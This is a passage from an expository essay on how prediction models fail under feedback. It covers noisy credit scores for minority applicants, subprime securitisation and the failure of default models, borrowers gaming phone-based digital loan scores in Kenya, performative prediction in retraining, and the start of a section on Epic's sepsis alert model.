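Banks approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of other applicants in Blattner and Nelson's data. The researchers used their model to calculate what would happen if the score were equally precise for both groups and nothing else changed, including the true risks. In this scenario, the approval rate for minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points, which would remove about half of the gap. Nearly half of this increase would come from fewer refusals of people whom a fully informed lender would have approved.

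For low-income applicants, the same change added only 0.8 points. Better information also exposed some borrowers whom lenders had approved by mistake, which offset much of the gain. The estimate for this group is also less certain, because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to low-income people. The finding that better data would halve the gap therefore applies to minority applicants and should not be extended to everyone with a poor credit history. It also depends on a simplified market in which lenders compete perfectly and decide only whether to lend, not what interest rate to charge.

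*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) may seem to cast doubt on these findings. It used confidential data on mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019, when lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. After accounting for credit scores, debts, loan size and other risk factors, it found an unexplained gap of only 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 points in a similar study of the early 1990s. Missing information about risk probably explained some of the 2-point gap.

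The two studies address different questions. Bhutta and colleagues tested whether lenders treat applicants with the same recorded risk differently, and they explicitly set aside noise in credit files. In their analysis, a low credit score counts as an explanation for a refusal even if the score poorly reflects that applicant's risk. A lender can follow the same rules for everyone and still turn away more good borrowers from the group with noisier scores, so stricter enforcement of equal treatment would not fix the problem. Bhutta and colleagues suggest better credit history data as one way to reduce the disparities.

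### How a refusal keeps a file thin

Each loan that a person repays adds information to the file. Suppose, as a simplification, that every account gives an independent reading of true risk with noise variance N. The average of n readings has noise variance N/n, so the weight on the score becomes

k = V / (V + N/n)

With group B's numbers, k is 0.17 after one account and 0.51 after five, so a member of that group would need about five accounts before a good record counted as much as it did for group A. Real files probably become informative more slowly, because real accounts are not independent. Someone who loses a job, for example, may miss payments on all of them at once.

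A person whom lenders refuse at the start can't build up these accounts. The next lender sees the same thin file, gives the score little weight and may refuse as well. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", after the term for effects that outlast their cause. They present it as a possible consequence of their results and did not measure how often it happens.

The refusal also affects future models, because the training data will never show whether the applicant would have repaid. A bank could make some small loans to thin-file applicants to find out who repays, but it would bear the losses alone, while competitors could see in the bureaus' files who had repaid and offer those customers a better deal. Each bank therefore has a reason to leave the experiment to others.

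### New scores for American mortgages

Most American mortgages go through government programmes, and two companies under government control, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, buy a large part of them from lenders. Both had relied on an old FICO model, Classic FICO, since the late 1990s. Baynes (2026) reports in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* that the companies' regulator opened VantageScore 4.0 to all lenders in September 2026. It plans to retire Classic FICO in September 2028, when a newer FICO model, 10T, should become widely available. VantageScore 4.0 accounted for more than 20% of the mortgages securitised in October, according to company figures in Rodriguez (2026), *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*.

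The newer models use "trended" data, which show how a borrower's balances have changed over time, and they include rent payments when the file has them. According to The Mortgage Reports, VantageScore 4.0 can also score people with shorter histories than Classic FICO requires. VantageScore (2026) puts the number of additional people at 33 million. But these people have some of the shortest files, so their scores are likely to be among the noisiest estimates of risk.

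The change has made the measurement error in scores easier to see. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) quotes an executive at a large lender who describes borrowers with a Classic FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. A loan originator in the same article expects people with thicker files to do worse on the new score. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use the same price grid for both scores, and lenders may choose between them. If lenders pick each borrower's higher score, they will select for errors in the borrower's favour. If the two scores were equally noisy and their errors unrelated, the higher one would be too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the noise. The real figure is probably smaller because both scores draw on the same files. Averaging the two scores instead would reduce the noise.

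The companies and outside researchers disagree about which score predicts default best. VantageScore published a comparison that favoured its own model over Classic FICO. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied in National Mortgage News that the comparison's most striking results came from loans with a Classic FICO score of 720 or less. On the full sample, they found small differences, with Classic FICO slightly ahead on two of three measures. VantageScore responded there that the critics had ignored several studies in its favour, and that even the independent studies they cited found its score better at identifying high-risk borrowers.

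The critics have a good point about the sample, because restricting it by one score removes much of that score's variation and leaves more of the other's, which tends to make the other score look better. But the full sample has a similar problem. The historical data that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released cover loans they bought between 2013 and 2025, all approved by lenders when Classic FICO was the required score. The data include no outcomes for refused applicants, so they can't show which score would best identify the good borrowers among those applicants.

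FICO says on its marketing site that its new model, 10T, can use the same bureau data as VantageScore 4.0, and concludes, "The data isn't the difference. The model is." It cites an analysis by the actuarial firm Milliman in which 10T predicted default better, especially for first-time buyers. FICO commissioned a Milliman comparison of the two scores, *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026). Even if 10T is the better model for borrowers as a whole, it may not narrow the gap between groups. In Blattner and Nelson's tests, changing the model barely affected the gap, and their 219 variables already included changes in debt balances over time, so trended data alone are unlikely to remove much of the extra noise.

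Rent records and cash-flow data (the record of money entering and leaving a bank account) are more promising because they can add information about people who have never had a loan. Suppose the lender in the invented example gets a second, independent reading with a noise standard deviation of 1 for every applicant. Its total weight on the evidence rises from 0.50 to 0.67 for group A and much more, from 0.17 to 0.55, for group B, which has the noisier score. Similarly, in Blattner and Nelson's model, the gap in mistaken refusals between the groups grew when they removed all the information that lenders have besides the credit score.

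Extra data doesn't always help, as the payday records show. People who take payday loans are often behind on their other debts already, so the new records may have repeated much of what was in the files. Rent data can't help tenants whose landlords don't report it to the bureaus. HUD, the federal housing department, has promised that the new scores will help millions of responsible renters qualify. To test that promise, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of scores with and without rent or cash-flow data for thin-file applicants. Records of approved mortgages aren't enough for this, because the comparison has to include applicants whom lenders refused.

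## Mortgage default models after loans began to be sold on

Mortgage default models learn from approved loans, so their predictions depend on lenders continuing to check applicants for things the credit file doesn't show. In the American subprime market, which serves people with damaged credit records, lenders had less and less reason to make these checks after about 2000, because they were selling most of their loans.

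In securitisation, investors buy a lender's loans as a pool and receive the borrowers' repayments. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) reports that the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Rating agencies and investors used statistical models of default to judge the pools. Defaults then far exceeded the predictions, and an index tied to top-rated subprime securities fell by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007.

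### Hard and soft information

Liberti and Petersen (2019) define hard information as quantitative, easy to store and possible to pass on impersonally. For a mortgage, the main hard information is the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Borrowers with high ratios tend to have less wealth and to default more.

Soft information is anything a lender can find out but can't easily document or prove to someone else. A loan officer who meets an applicant may learn how secure her job is and whether she expects large expenses. Both examples come from *Subprime mortgage crisis*, a University of Michigan press release about the research. The officer may also realise that an appraiser has exaggerated the value of the house. Finding such things out takes time, which the lender has to pay for.

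### Why a lender stops asking

Rajan and colleagues model the lender's decision as a four-step process with three types of borrower: safe ones, riskier ones who are still profitable, and bad ones, who lose the lender money at any interest rate.

1. The lender sees the hard information for free, and it makes the applicant look strong, middling or weak.
2. Strong applicants get a loan at a low rate and weak ones get none. For a middling applicant, the lender decides whether to pay for soft information.
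3. The lender offers a loan at some interest rate, or refuses.
4. Investors buy a fraction α of the loans. They see the hard information and the interest rate, but can't see the soft information or whether the lender collected any.

If a borrower repays with probability θ, and a default returns nothing, a loan of $1 at interest rate r has an expected profit of

v = θ(1 + r) − 1

In an invented example, suppose 100 middling applicants each want to borrow $100,000 at 10% interest. Ninety have a 0.96 probability of repaying, for an expected profit of $5,600 each. The other ten have a 0.70 probability of repaying, for an expected loss of $23,000 each. The lender can find out which group each applicant belongs to by spending $500 per applicant.

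A lender that keeps its loans should spend the money, because $50,000 of questions prevents $230,000 of losses. Now suppose that it sells a fraction α, and that investors believe it has screened everyone and pay $105,600 per loan. A bad loan then earns the lender $5,600 if it is among those sold and costs $23,000 if not. Skipping the questions saves $50,000 and lets in ten bad loans, so it pays when

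10 × [5,600α − 23,000(1 − α)] + 50,000 > 0

which is true once α exceeds about 63%.

Investors in the model realise that the lender has stopped screening and cut the price they pay to $102,740, the average value of an unscreened loan. They can't verify soft information, so they won't pay extra for a lender's claim to have screened. Even at the lower price, a lender that sells more than about 70% of its loans still does better by not asking the questions. Rajan and colleagues prove more generally that lenders screen fully only when the share of loans they sell is low enough, and rely on hard information alone once it is high enough.

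In the example, the default rate among middling borrowers rises from 4% to 6.6%, although their credit scores and loan-to-value ratios are the same as before. A model fitted to the screened loans would still predict 4%.

### Interest rates as a trace of what lenders knew

Only the lender can observe soft information directly, but it should affect interest rates. In the model, a lender that asks questions will find some safe borrowers among the middling applicants and offer them a lower rate. People with the same hard information then pay different rates, until the lender stops asking questions and charges them all the same rate.

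Rajan and colleagues tested this on about 2.9 million securitised subprime loans for home purchases, issued from 1997 to 2006. For each year, they calculated how much of the variation in interest rates the credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained. The share was 3% in 1997, 14% in 2000, 32% in 2003 and almost 50% in 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also narrowed. It narrowed about three times as fast for scores below 600, where soft information should matter most, as for higher scores.

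Cheaper funding might also explain worse loans, since it lets lenders accept riskier customers. But lenders would presumably charge those customers more, which would widen the spread of interest rates at a given credit score. More standardised contracts are a better explanation for narrower spreads, but the pattern remained after controlling for narrowing in other contract terms.

*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the published version of the study, distinguishes variables that lenders report to investors from those they don't. Lenders have an incentive to make loans that look good on the reported variables, even if the unreported ones point to a worse borrower. This claim is broader than the one in the 2009 working paper, where lenders mainly fail to collect information, because it also covers lenders who know about a problem and ignore it.

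The 2015 article also reports that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased. This fits the theory well, because the rate had stopped reflecting a loan officer's judgment and repeated what the credit score already showed. However, an economic shock that hit borrowers regardless of their rates could have had a similar effect.

### Predictions from the early loans

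In the 2009 working paper, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to 267,511 loans issued from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of subprime loans. The model's main inputs were credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and level of documentation. They then used the model unchanged to predict how many later borrowers would default within two years.

| Year of loan | Average credit score | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
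|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 611 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2002 | 624 | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 2003 | 637 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 2004 | 639 | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 2005 | 639 | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 636 | 7.7% | 33.2% |

Between 2001 and 2004 the predicted default rate halved, probably in part because credit scores rose. Actual defaults fell much less and then rose sharply. The actual default rate for 2006 loans is slightly too low, because the data ended in May 2008, before some of those loans were two years old.

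As the theory predicts, the errors were largest for loans with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. Among the 2006 loans, a credit score 70 points lower was associated with an error about 8 percentage points larger, and a loan-to-value ratio 10 points higher with an error about 2 points larger.

Refitting the model with newer loans reduced its errors but left them large. When Rajan and colleagues used all loans from earlier years, the average error fell from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 loans and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for 2006 loans. The test favored the model, since nobody in 2006 could have known how many of the 2005 borrowers would default over the next two years.

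Another check compared loans with full and low documentation. Borrowers with full documentation prove their income and assets, which leaves less for a loan officer to discover. For 2006 loans, the refitted models underpredicted defaults by 9.8 points for full documentation and 20.1 points for low documentation. For 2001 and 2002 loans, the two groups did not differ significantly. Both kinds of loan were concentrated in much the same zip codes, so differences in local house prices or job losses can't easily explain the 2006 gap. But the comparison assumes that both kinds of borrower were equally sensitive to a downturn, and people who couldn't document a steady income may have been more vulnerable.

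The researchers also ran a placebo test, in which the theory predicts no failure. They used low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 to predict defaults on those from 1999, and then loans from 1997 to 1999 to predict defaults on those from 2000. The average errors were only 0.9 and 1.0 points, and neither differed significantly from zero.

### Falling house prices

Falling house prices are the obvious rival explanation. A borrower who can't keep up the payments can avoid default by selling the house, but only if it is worth more than the loan. Rajan and colleagues agree that falling prices caused many of the defaults on loans from 2005 and 2006.

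To measure how much of the error came from house prices, one test gave the model the actual change in prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. This left 4.9 of the original 8.3 points of error for 2005 loans and 6.1 of 15.1 for 2006 loans, or about half overall. The adjustment made little difference for loans from 2001 to 2004. National house prices didn't fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007, so a national decline can't account for the errors on those loans.

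House prices may also explain some of the remaining half of the error, so it does not cleanly measure the effect of securitisation. State averages hide steep falls in particular towns. House prices had also mostly risen in the years used to fit the model, so the data contained little evidence of how borrowers behave when prices drop. Rajan and colleagues acknowledge that securitisation and house prices may have made each other's effects worse.

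Default models also kept failing after private-label securitisation had nearly disappeared. The share of new first mortgages going into private-label securities, which are issued without the backing of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a government agency, fell from about 42% in 2006 to 2% by 2019. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, trained models on mortgages from each year between 2004 and 2016 and tested them on every other year. A model trained on 2009 purchase loans overpredicted defaults on 2015 loans by 42%, even when it used the actual later changes in house prices, unemployment and mortgage rates. Random forests, a flexible machine learning method that combines many decision trees, usually did worse than the traditional statistical model.

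Kiefer and Mayock offer a different explanation. A loan-to-value ratio recorded when the loan is made predicts default largely through later events, such as a fall in the value of the house, and its link to default varies with the economy. Among 2007 loans, borrowers who made no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those with a ratio below 60%. For 2016 purchase loans, the difference was 0.9 points.

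These results show that default models can fail without a boom in private-label securitisation. They also weaken the placebo test, because Kiefer and Mayock found that predictions carry over fairly well between years with similar economies. Their model trained on 2012 purchase loans was never off by more than 20% for the years 2013 to 2016. The early model may have worked for 1999 and 2000 simply because conditions had hardly changed.

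The results don't rule out an effect of securitisation before the crisis. Lenders also kept selling loans after 2008. In 2019, they sold 42% of new first mortgages to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac and securitised 19% through the government agency Ginnie Mae. These are well-informed buyers, though, and lenders have to deal with them repeatedly.

The interest rates are the hardest evidence to explain by the economy alone, because a lender sets the rate before anyone knows what will happen to the price of the house. Lenders probably stopped using soft information as they sold more loans, and this probably made defaults worse, but how much worse is much less certain.

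### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of statistical relations from past data to predict the effects of a new policy. Those relations result from people's decisions, which change when the policy changes. The classic example is the historical relation between inflation and unemployment, which some economists wrongly treated as a set of combinations from which a government could choose. Rajan and colleagues apply the critique to default models. The growing market for loans was enough to change lenders' incentives, even without a change in government policy.

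This is also a case of the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Nobody had to alter the formula for the credit score. Among people who received loans, a given score used to go with a certain default rate partly because loan officers had turned away applicants with acceptable numbers and poor prospects. Investors treated that default rate as a property of the score. By buying loans on the strength of the score, they removed the lenders' reason to screen, and with it part of the connection between score and repayment. In symbols, the quantity that the models estimated was

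P(default | hard information, loan granted)

and this can change whenever lenders change how they grant loans, even if every applicant stays the same. There is an adversarial element too, since lenders had their own goals and responded to what investors would pay for. Rajan and colleagues found no sign that borrowers had inflated their own scores, which would be a separate problem.

The rating agencies were slow to adjust. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, after the market had already fallen. Rajan and colleagues also looked at how large a loss each pool from 2005 and 2006 could absorb before its top-rated securities lost money. If the agencies had foreseen the defaults, the pools with the largest prediction errors should have been built to absorb larger losses, but the relation was weak at best.

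Training on a longer history of loans may not fix the problem. Rajan and colleagues warn that it can make predictions worse by mixing data from before and after the change. But Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of good and bad years generally made the traditional models more stable, though it did little for random forests. Both can be right, because a mix of years helps when similar economic conditions return, but older loans contain little information about a new way of lending.

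It also takes two years to learn whether a new loan defaults within two years, which delays its use as training data, but its interest rate is known immediately. By 2003, the credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained about ten times as much of the variation in interest rates as in 1997. Anyone who repeated this calculation each year could have seen, well before the defaults arrived, that lenders were changing how they priced loans.

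## Loan scores from phone use, and people who act to raise them

In the subprime market, lenders changed their behaviour once investors bought loans based on a score. Borrowers can also respond to a score, and they have more opportunities to do so when it depends on things they do every day.

Digital credit consists mostly of small, short-term, high-interest loans that people in many African countries take out through mobile money accounts. An app records how the applicant uses the phone, including calls, movements and social media, and a model turns these records into a score. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a 2018 estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson) found that most borrowers in Malawi repaid late and incurred high fees, but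 that access to the loans had no negative effect on their financial well-being.

Phone use predicts repayment, but sending more texts doesn't make anyone better able to repay. Björkegren and colleagues retell a 2015 news story about a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

### An applicant's best response

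Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this situation as a game. A "jury" publishes a rule f that gives each applicant +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). An applicant with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and chooses the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Applicants gain 2 by going from rejection to acceptance, so they change their features only if the cheapest way to qualify costs less than 2. The jury wants to classify people by their original features.

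Their example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books at home, which correlates with success at school. Parents who know this can buy "an attic full of unread books". Suppose the school wants families with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 50 books to every family. If the school requires 100 books, families with 60 will buy 40 more. If it requires 150, only families who started with more than 100 will find it worth qualifying, so the school admits the families it wants, but many of them have to buy books that nobody reads. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove a related result for agents who report their own chance of success. Approval gives these agents a reason to exaggerate, but a suitably high cutoff can still sort them perfectly.

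The school's solution depends on costs having a simple form. Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for such costs, but prove that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard for general costs, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers the weaker goal of finding a rule that is only locally optimal.

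### A cheap feature and a costly one

Suppose a lender sets loan sizes by a linear score, so every small increase in the score is worth something to the applicant. If a feature has weight β and changing it by d costs the applicant (c/2)d², the net gain is βd − (c/2)d². This is largest when d = β/c, so people change a feature more when its weight is larger or when changing it costs less.

In an invented example, the lender looks at texts sent and calls received. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are unrelated. The right loan size, measured from the average, is 2 × texts + 1 × calls. Half the applicants don't know the lender's rule and change nothing. For the other half, c, which measures how hard each behavior is to change, is 0.5 for texts and 5 for calls, because it is harder to make other people phone you. Which half an applicant belongs to is unrelated to the right loan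 size.

With weights of 2 on texts and 1 on calls, informed applicants raise their texts by 2/0.5 = 4 and their calls by 1/5 = 0.2, which adds 2 × 4 + 1 × 0.2 = 8.2 to their scores. The lender can subtract the average increase of 4.1 from everyone's score. Informed applicants' scores are then 4.1 too high and everyone else's are 4.1 too low, for an average squared error of 4.1² ≈ 16.8.

| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Squared error before deployment | Squared error after |
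|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor before deployment | 2 | 1 | 0 | 16.8 |
| Calls only | 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Texts discounted | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Same loan for everyone | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The rule that predicted perfectly before deployment now does worse than ignoring phone data. Dropping texts prevents most of the damage but discards useful information. The discounted weights are close to the best possible.

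All of this damage comes from differences in how much applicants game the score. If everyone had sent the same number of extra texts, the lender could have subtracted the increase exactly. Gaming can even help the lender identify good borrowers if they are better at it than bad ones. In that case, Björkegren and colleagues' method tends to put more weight on features that are easy to change.

### The experiment in Kenya

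Björkegren and colleagues tested their method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people for using their phones like a certain type of person, such as a high earner. The payments were similar in size to typical digital loans.

In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour, which gave the researchers a baseline. In other weeks, the app paid a randomly chosen amount for one kind of action, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. From the responses, the researchers estimated c, the difficulty of changing each behaviour, as 0.035 for a text sent, 0.48 for a call made and 1.11 for a call received. By the formula d = β/c, an offer of one cent per action would lead to about 29 extra texts a week, but only two extra outgoing calls and one extra incoming call. People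 at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

The researchers then built two kinds of rule, each using at most three behaviours. The standard rule came from LASSO, a common regression method that drops weak predictors. For income, it added 0.63 cents per call made, deducted 0.40 cents per text sent and added a little for texts received. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction per text sent to 0.11 cents, and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

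In the last part of the study, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants saw only this offer, while others also saw the exact formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviours. The measure of performance was the typical gap between what the app paid someone and what it should have paid, given that person's real characteristics.

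Across all the characteristics tested, the standard rule's error was $3.78 when it was secret and $4.64 when participants could see it, an increase of 23%. Disclosing the robust rule raised its error by about 11%, from $3.71 to $4.13, which is 9.3% above the error of the secret standard rule. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reported about 8% instead of 9.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

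These percentages may not hold for lending. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so neither rule predicted it well. The difference between the two disclosed rules could easily be chance for income alone, and it becomes clear only when all the characteristics are pooled. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) explains that the researchers favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed enough. This tends to select cases that are sensitive to manipulation, so the standard rule may lose less than 23% elsewhere. The appendix also reports errors in the early estimates of gaming ability and costs, but the rules used in the experiment were close to the corrected ones.

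A lender that can't afford such an experiment could ask people how they expect others to respond. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experiment's measurements of how hard each behavior was to change. In simulations, even these rough estimates considerably improved the rule for income, but they made almost no difference to the rule for intelligence.

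### People who respond imperfectly

Unlike the perfectly informed applicants in the school example, participants who saw only the offer weren't good at guessing the rule. Of the estimated changes in their behaviour, 61% went in the opposite direction from what the rule rewarded. For instance, people trying to look like high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts. Many of these estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from no change. When participants could see the rule, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction.

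Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, looked outside experiments for evidence of how people respond to a cutoff. If people responded perfectly, everyone below the cutoff who could reach it would raise their score exactly that far, leaving a gap just below. American lenders commonly used a FICO score of 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans, yet scores in a 2003 dataset show no jump there. Restaurant ratings on Yelp also show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, even though restaurants can post fake reviews.

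The FICO evidence is weaker than it looks, because lenders also used other information and had different cutoffs. People could also have raised their scores without landing on exactly 620. New York's high school exams are a better example. The number of scores did jump at the pass mark while teachers could adjust the marks, and the jump disappeared after a grading reform in 2012. Teachers knew the cutoff and could change the score directly, whereas students could only study.

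Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a "noisy response" model, in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. A lender who allows for this sets a less extreme cutoff, so good applicants spend less to qualify. In the school example, if many families with 60 books never learn about the bar or buy too few books to reach it, a bar of 150 is higher than necessary.

### Gaming and improvement

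The changes in behaviour described so far have been useless to the lender, but some changes raise a score and also improve what it stands for. A student who studies to pass an exam, for example, also learns something. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines improvement as a response that causes a positive change in the target, here repayment, and gaming as one that changes the prediction but not the target. Telling them apart means asking how a person's repayment would have differed if she had changed her behaviour.

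Putting money into a mobile money account can make someone a safer borrower or only raise their loan score. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed the hope of a larger digital loan among their top five reasons for saving in these accounts. Someone who builds up savings over a year has money for bad months and may well become a safer borrower. Borrowing from a cousin the day before applying and returning the money the day after changes only the score.

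Past data can't easily show which behaviours are worth rewarding. Savers may default less because savings protect them, or because careful people both save and repay. According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), earlier research showed that rewarding improvement always requires solving this kind of causal problem. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) suggests using people's responses to solve it. If a lender starts rewarding savings and people save more but default as often as before, savings were probably only a sign of careful borrowers.

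The robust rule in Kenya is based on the assumption that changing a behaviour doesn't change the target. This is reasonable when the behaviour is sending texts and the target is income. But a lender who applied the rule to savings might give them less weight because they are easy to change, and so discourage borrowers from saving, which would have helped them repay.

### When retraining settles down

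Many companies respond to changing behaviour by retraining their models on new data, which can change the behaviour again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this process. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. The paper's example is a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Strategic classification derives the change in the data from each person's rewards and costs, while performative prediction assumes only that the data change smoothly with the model, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains.

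Let D(θ) be the data that result when a bank uses a model with parameters θ. The model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower error on D(θ), so retraining it on D(θ) would give the same model back. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower error when each is judged on the data that result from its own use.

A simple case from Perdomo and colleagues, with invented numbers, shows the difference. Half of the applicants are risky (x = 1) and half are safe (x = −1). The bank predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θx, and the actual rate is

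0.5 + (0.2 + 0.25θ)x

where 0.25θ is the effect of the interest rates that the bank sets from its predictions. If the bank treats everyone alike (θ = 0), 70% of risky applicants default. After retraining, the bank predicts 70% and charges them more, and 75% default. The next rounds give 76.3% and 76.6%, and the process settles at θ = 0.2/(1 − 0.25) = 0.267, where the bank predicts 76.7% and 76.7% default.

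The optimal model has θ = 0.2/(1 − 2 × 0.25) = 0.4. It predicts that 90% of risky applicants will default, and 80% do. Its predictions are too extreme, but its average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because the outcomes have become more lopsided and so easier to predict. A bank that chose its model by this measure would reduce its prediction error partly by pushing weak borrowers into default, so even a low error on the model's own data is only a proxy for good lending.

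Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it reaches a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function that training minimises, and β is the maximum rate at which that function's slope can change. If the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If it fails, retraining can go back and forth forever. For example, if everyone defaults whenever the bank predicts a default risk below 50% and nobody defaults otherwise, the predictions alternate between 100% and 0%.

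In a simulation with three features, Björkegren and colleagues found that retraining cycled between putting a large weight on the most manipulable feature and putting almost none on it. Each new rule looked accurate on its training data but failed once people changed their behavior in response. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse again. When the rule was meant to predict intelligence, the result was eventually worse than with no retraining.

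Noise in how applicants respond may help keep a lending rule stable. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that if most applicants respond perfectly to a cutoff and a few don't respond at all, no stable rule exists. Stable rules exist again when responses are noisy, because a small change in the rule no longer makes a whole group of people change their behavior at once.

Later research extends the theory to more situations. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review with the same main title, covers models that compete with each other and people who lose trust after bad predictions. It also describes a result showing that retraining settles for generative models trained partly on their own output if the amount of generated data is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports related results for language models. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a way to slow retraining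 down by preventing large jumps between rounds. None of these methods guarantees that the stable point is good for borrowers.

### Secrecy and the applicant's claim to an explanation

Lenders often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. In the Kenyan experiment this worked fairly well, since people who couldn't see the rule mostly guessed wrong. But Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak, and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did. Secrecy protects a lender better against ordinary applicants, who take out one small loan at a time, than against someone able to experiment for months. When such a person succeeds, the lender may find out only after losing the money.

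Applicants also have a claim to an explanation when a lender refuses them. Björkegren and colleagues cite the European Union's data protection law, which requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. Without this information, an applicant can't dispute an error in her records or find out what to do differently.

The experiment suggests that a lender could meet this claim in full by publishing the formula, and would lose a moderate amount of accuracy if it first gave less weight to behaviour that is easy to change. This conclusion is probably too optimistic about fraud, because the participants could only change their own behaviour on their own phones, while a fraudster can invent applicants. A lender would need separate checks for invented applicants, such as a limit on loans to new SIM cards, whether or not it published the formula.

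An explanation of a loan score is more useful to an honest applicant when the score depends on things that affect her ability to repay. If the lender tells her that she received too few calls, she can ask her friends to call more often, which helps neither her nor the lender. But she may be able to become a safer borrower if she learns that her savings ran out every month before payday, and the lender then has less reason to hide the rule.

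## A hospital sepsis alarm outside the conditions it was built for

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* cites an estimate of 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths worldwide in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes, so many hospitals use software that scores every patient and alerts staff when a score is high.

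Doctors' actions affect both a sepsis model's inputs and its label, and the mix of patients in a hospital can change within weeks. These problems arise even though patients don't try to raise their sepsis scores the way some borrowers try to raise their loan scores.

### How the Epic Sepsis Model produces a score

Epic Systems makes medical records software that runs in 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company built the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

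The first version is a logistic regression, which in general has the form

score = 100 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x is a fact from the patient's record, and each b is a weight that Epic estimated from its training data. One input is whether the patient has received antibiotics. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

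### What counts as sepsis

No single test can confirm sepsis, so developers need a rule for labelling past cases. Epic's first label relied on billing codes. Like cost-of-care data, these codes are recorded so that hospitals get paid, and they are a poor guide to when the sepsis began.

Other definitions use clinical data. Dutta and colleagues applied three of them to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The AUC figures are for the second version of Epic's model.

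| Definition | Main use | Main criteria | Sepsis cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | Culture and antibiotics, with organ dysfunction | 5,832 | 0.89 |
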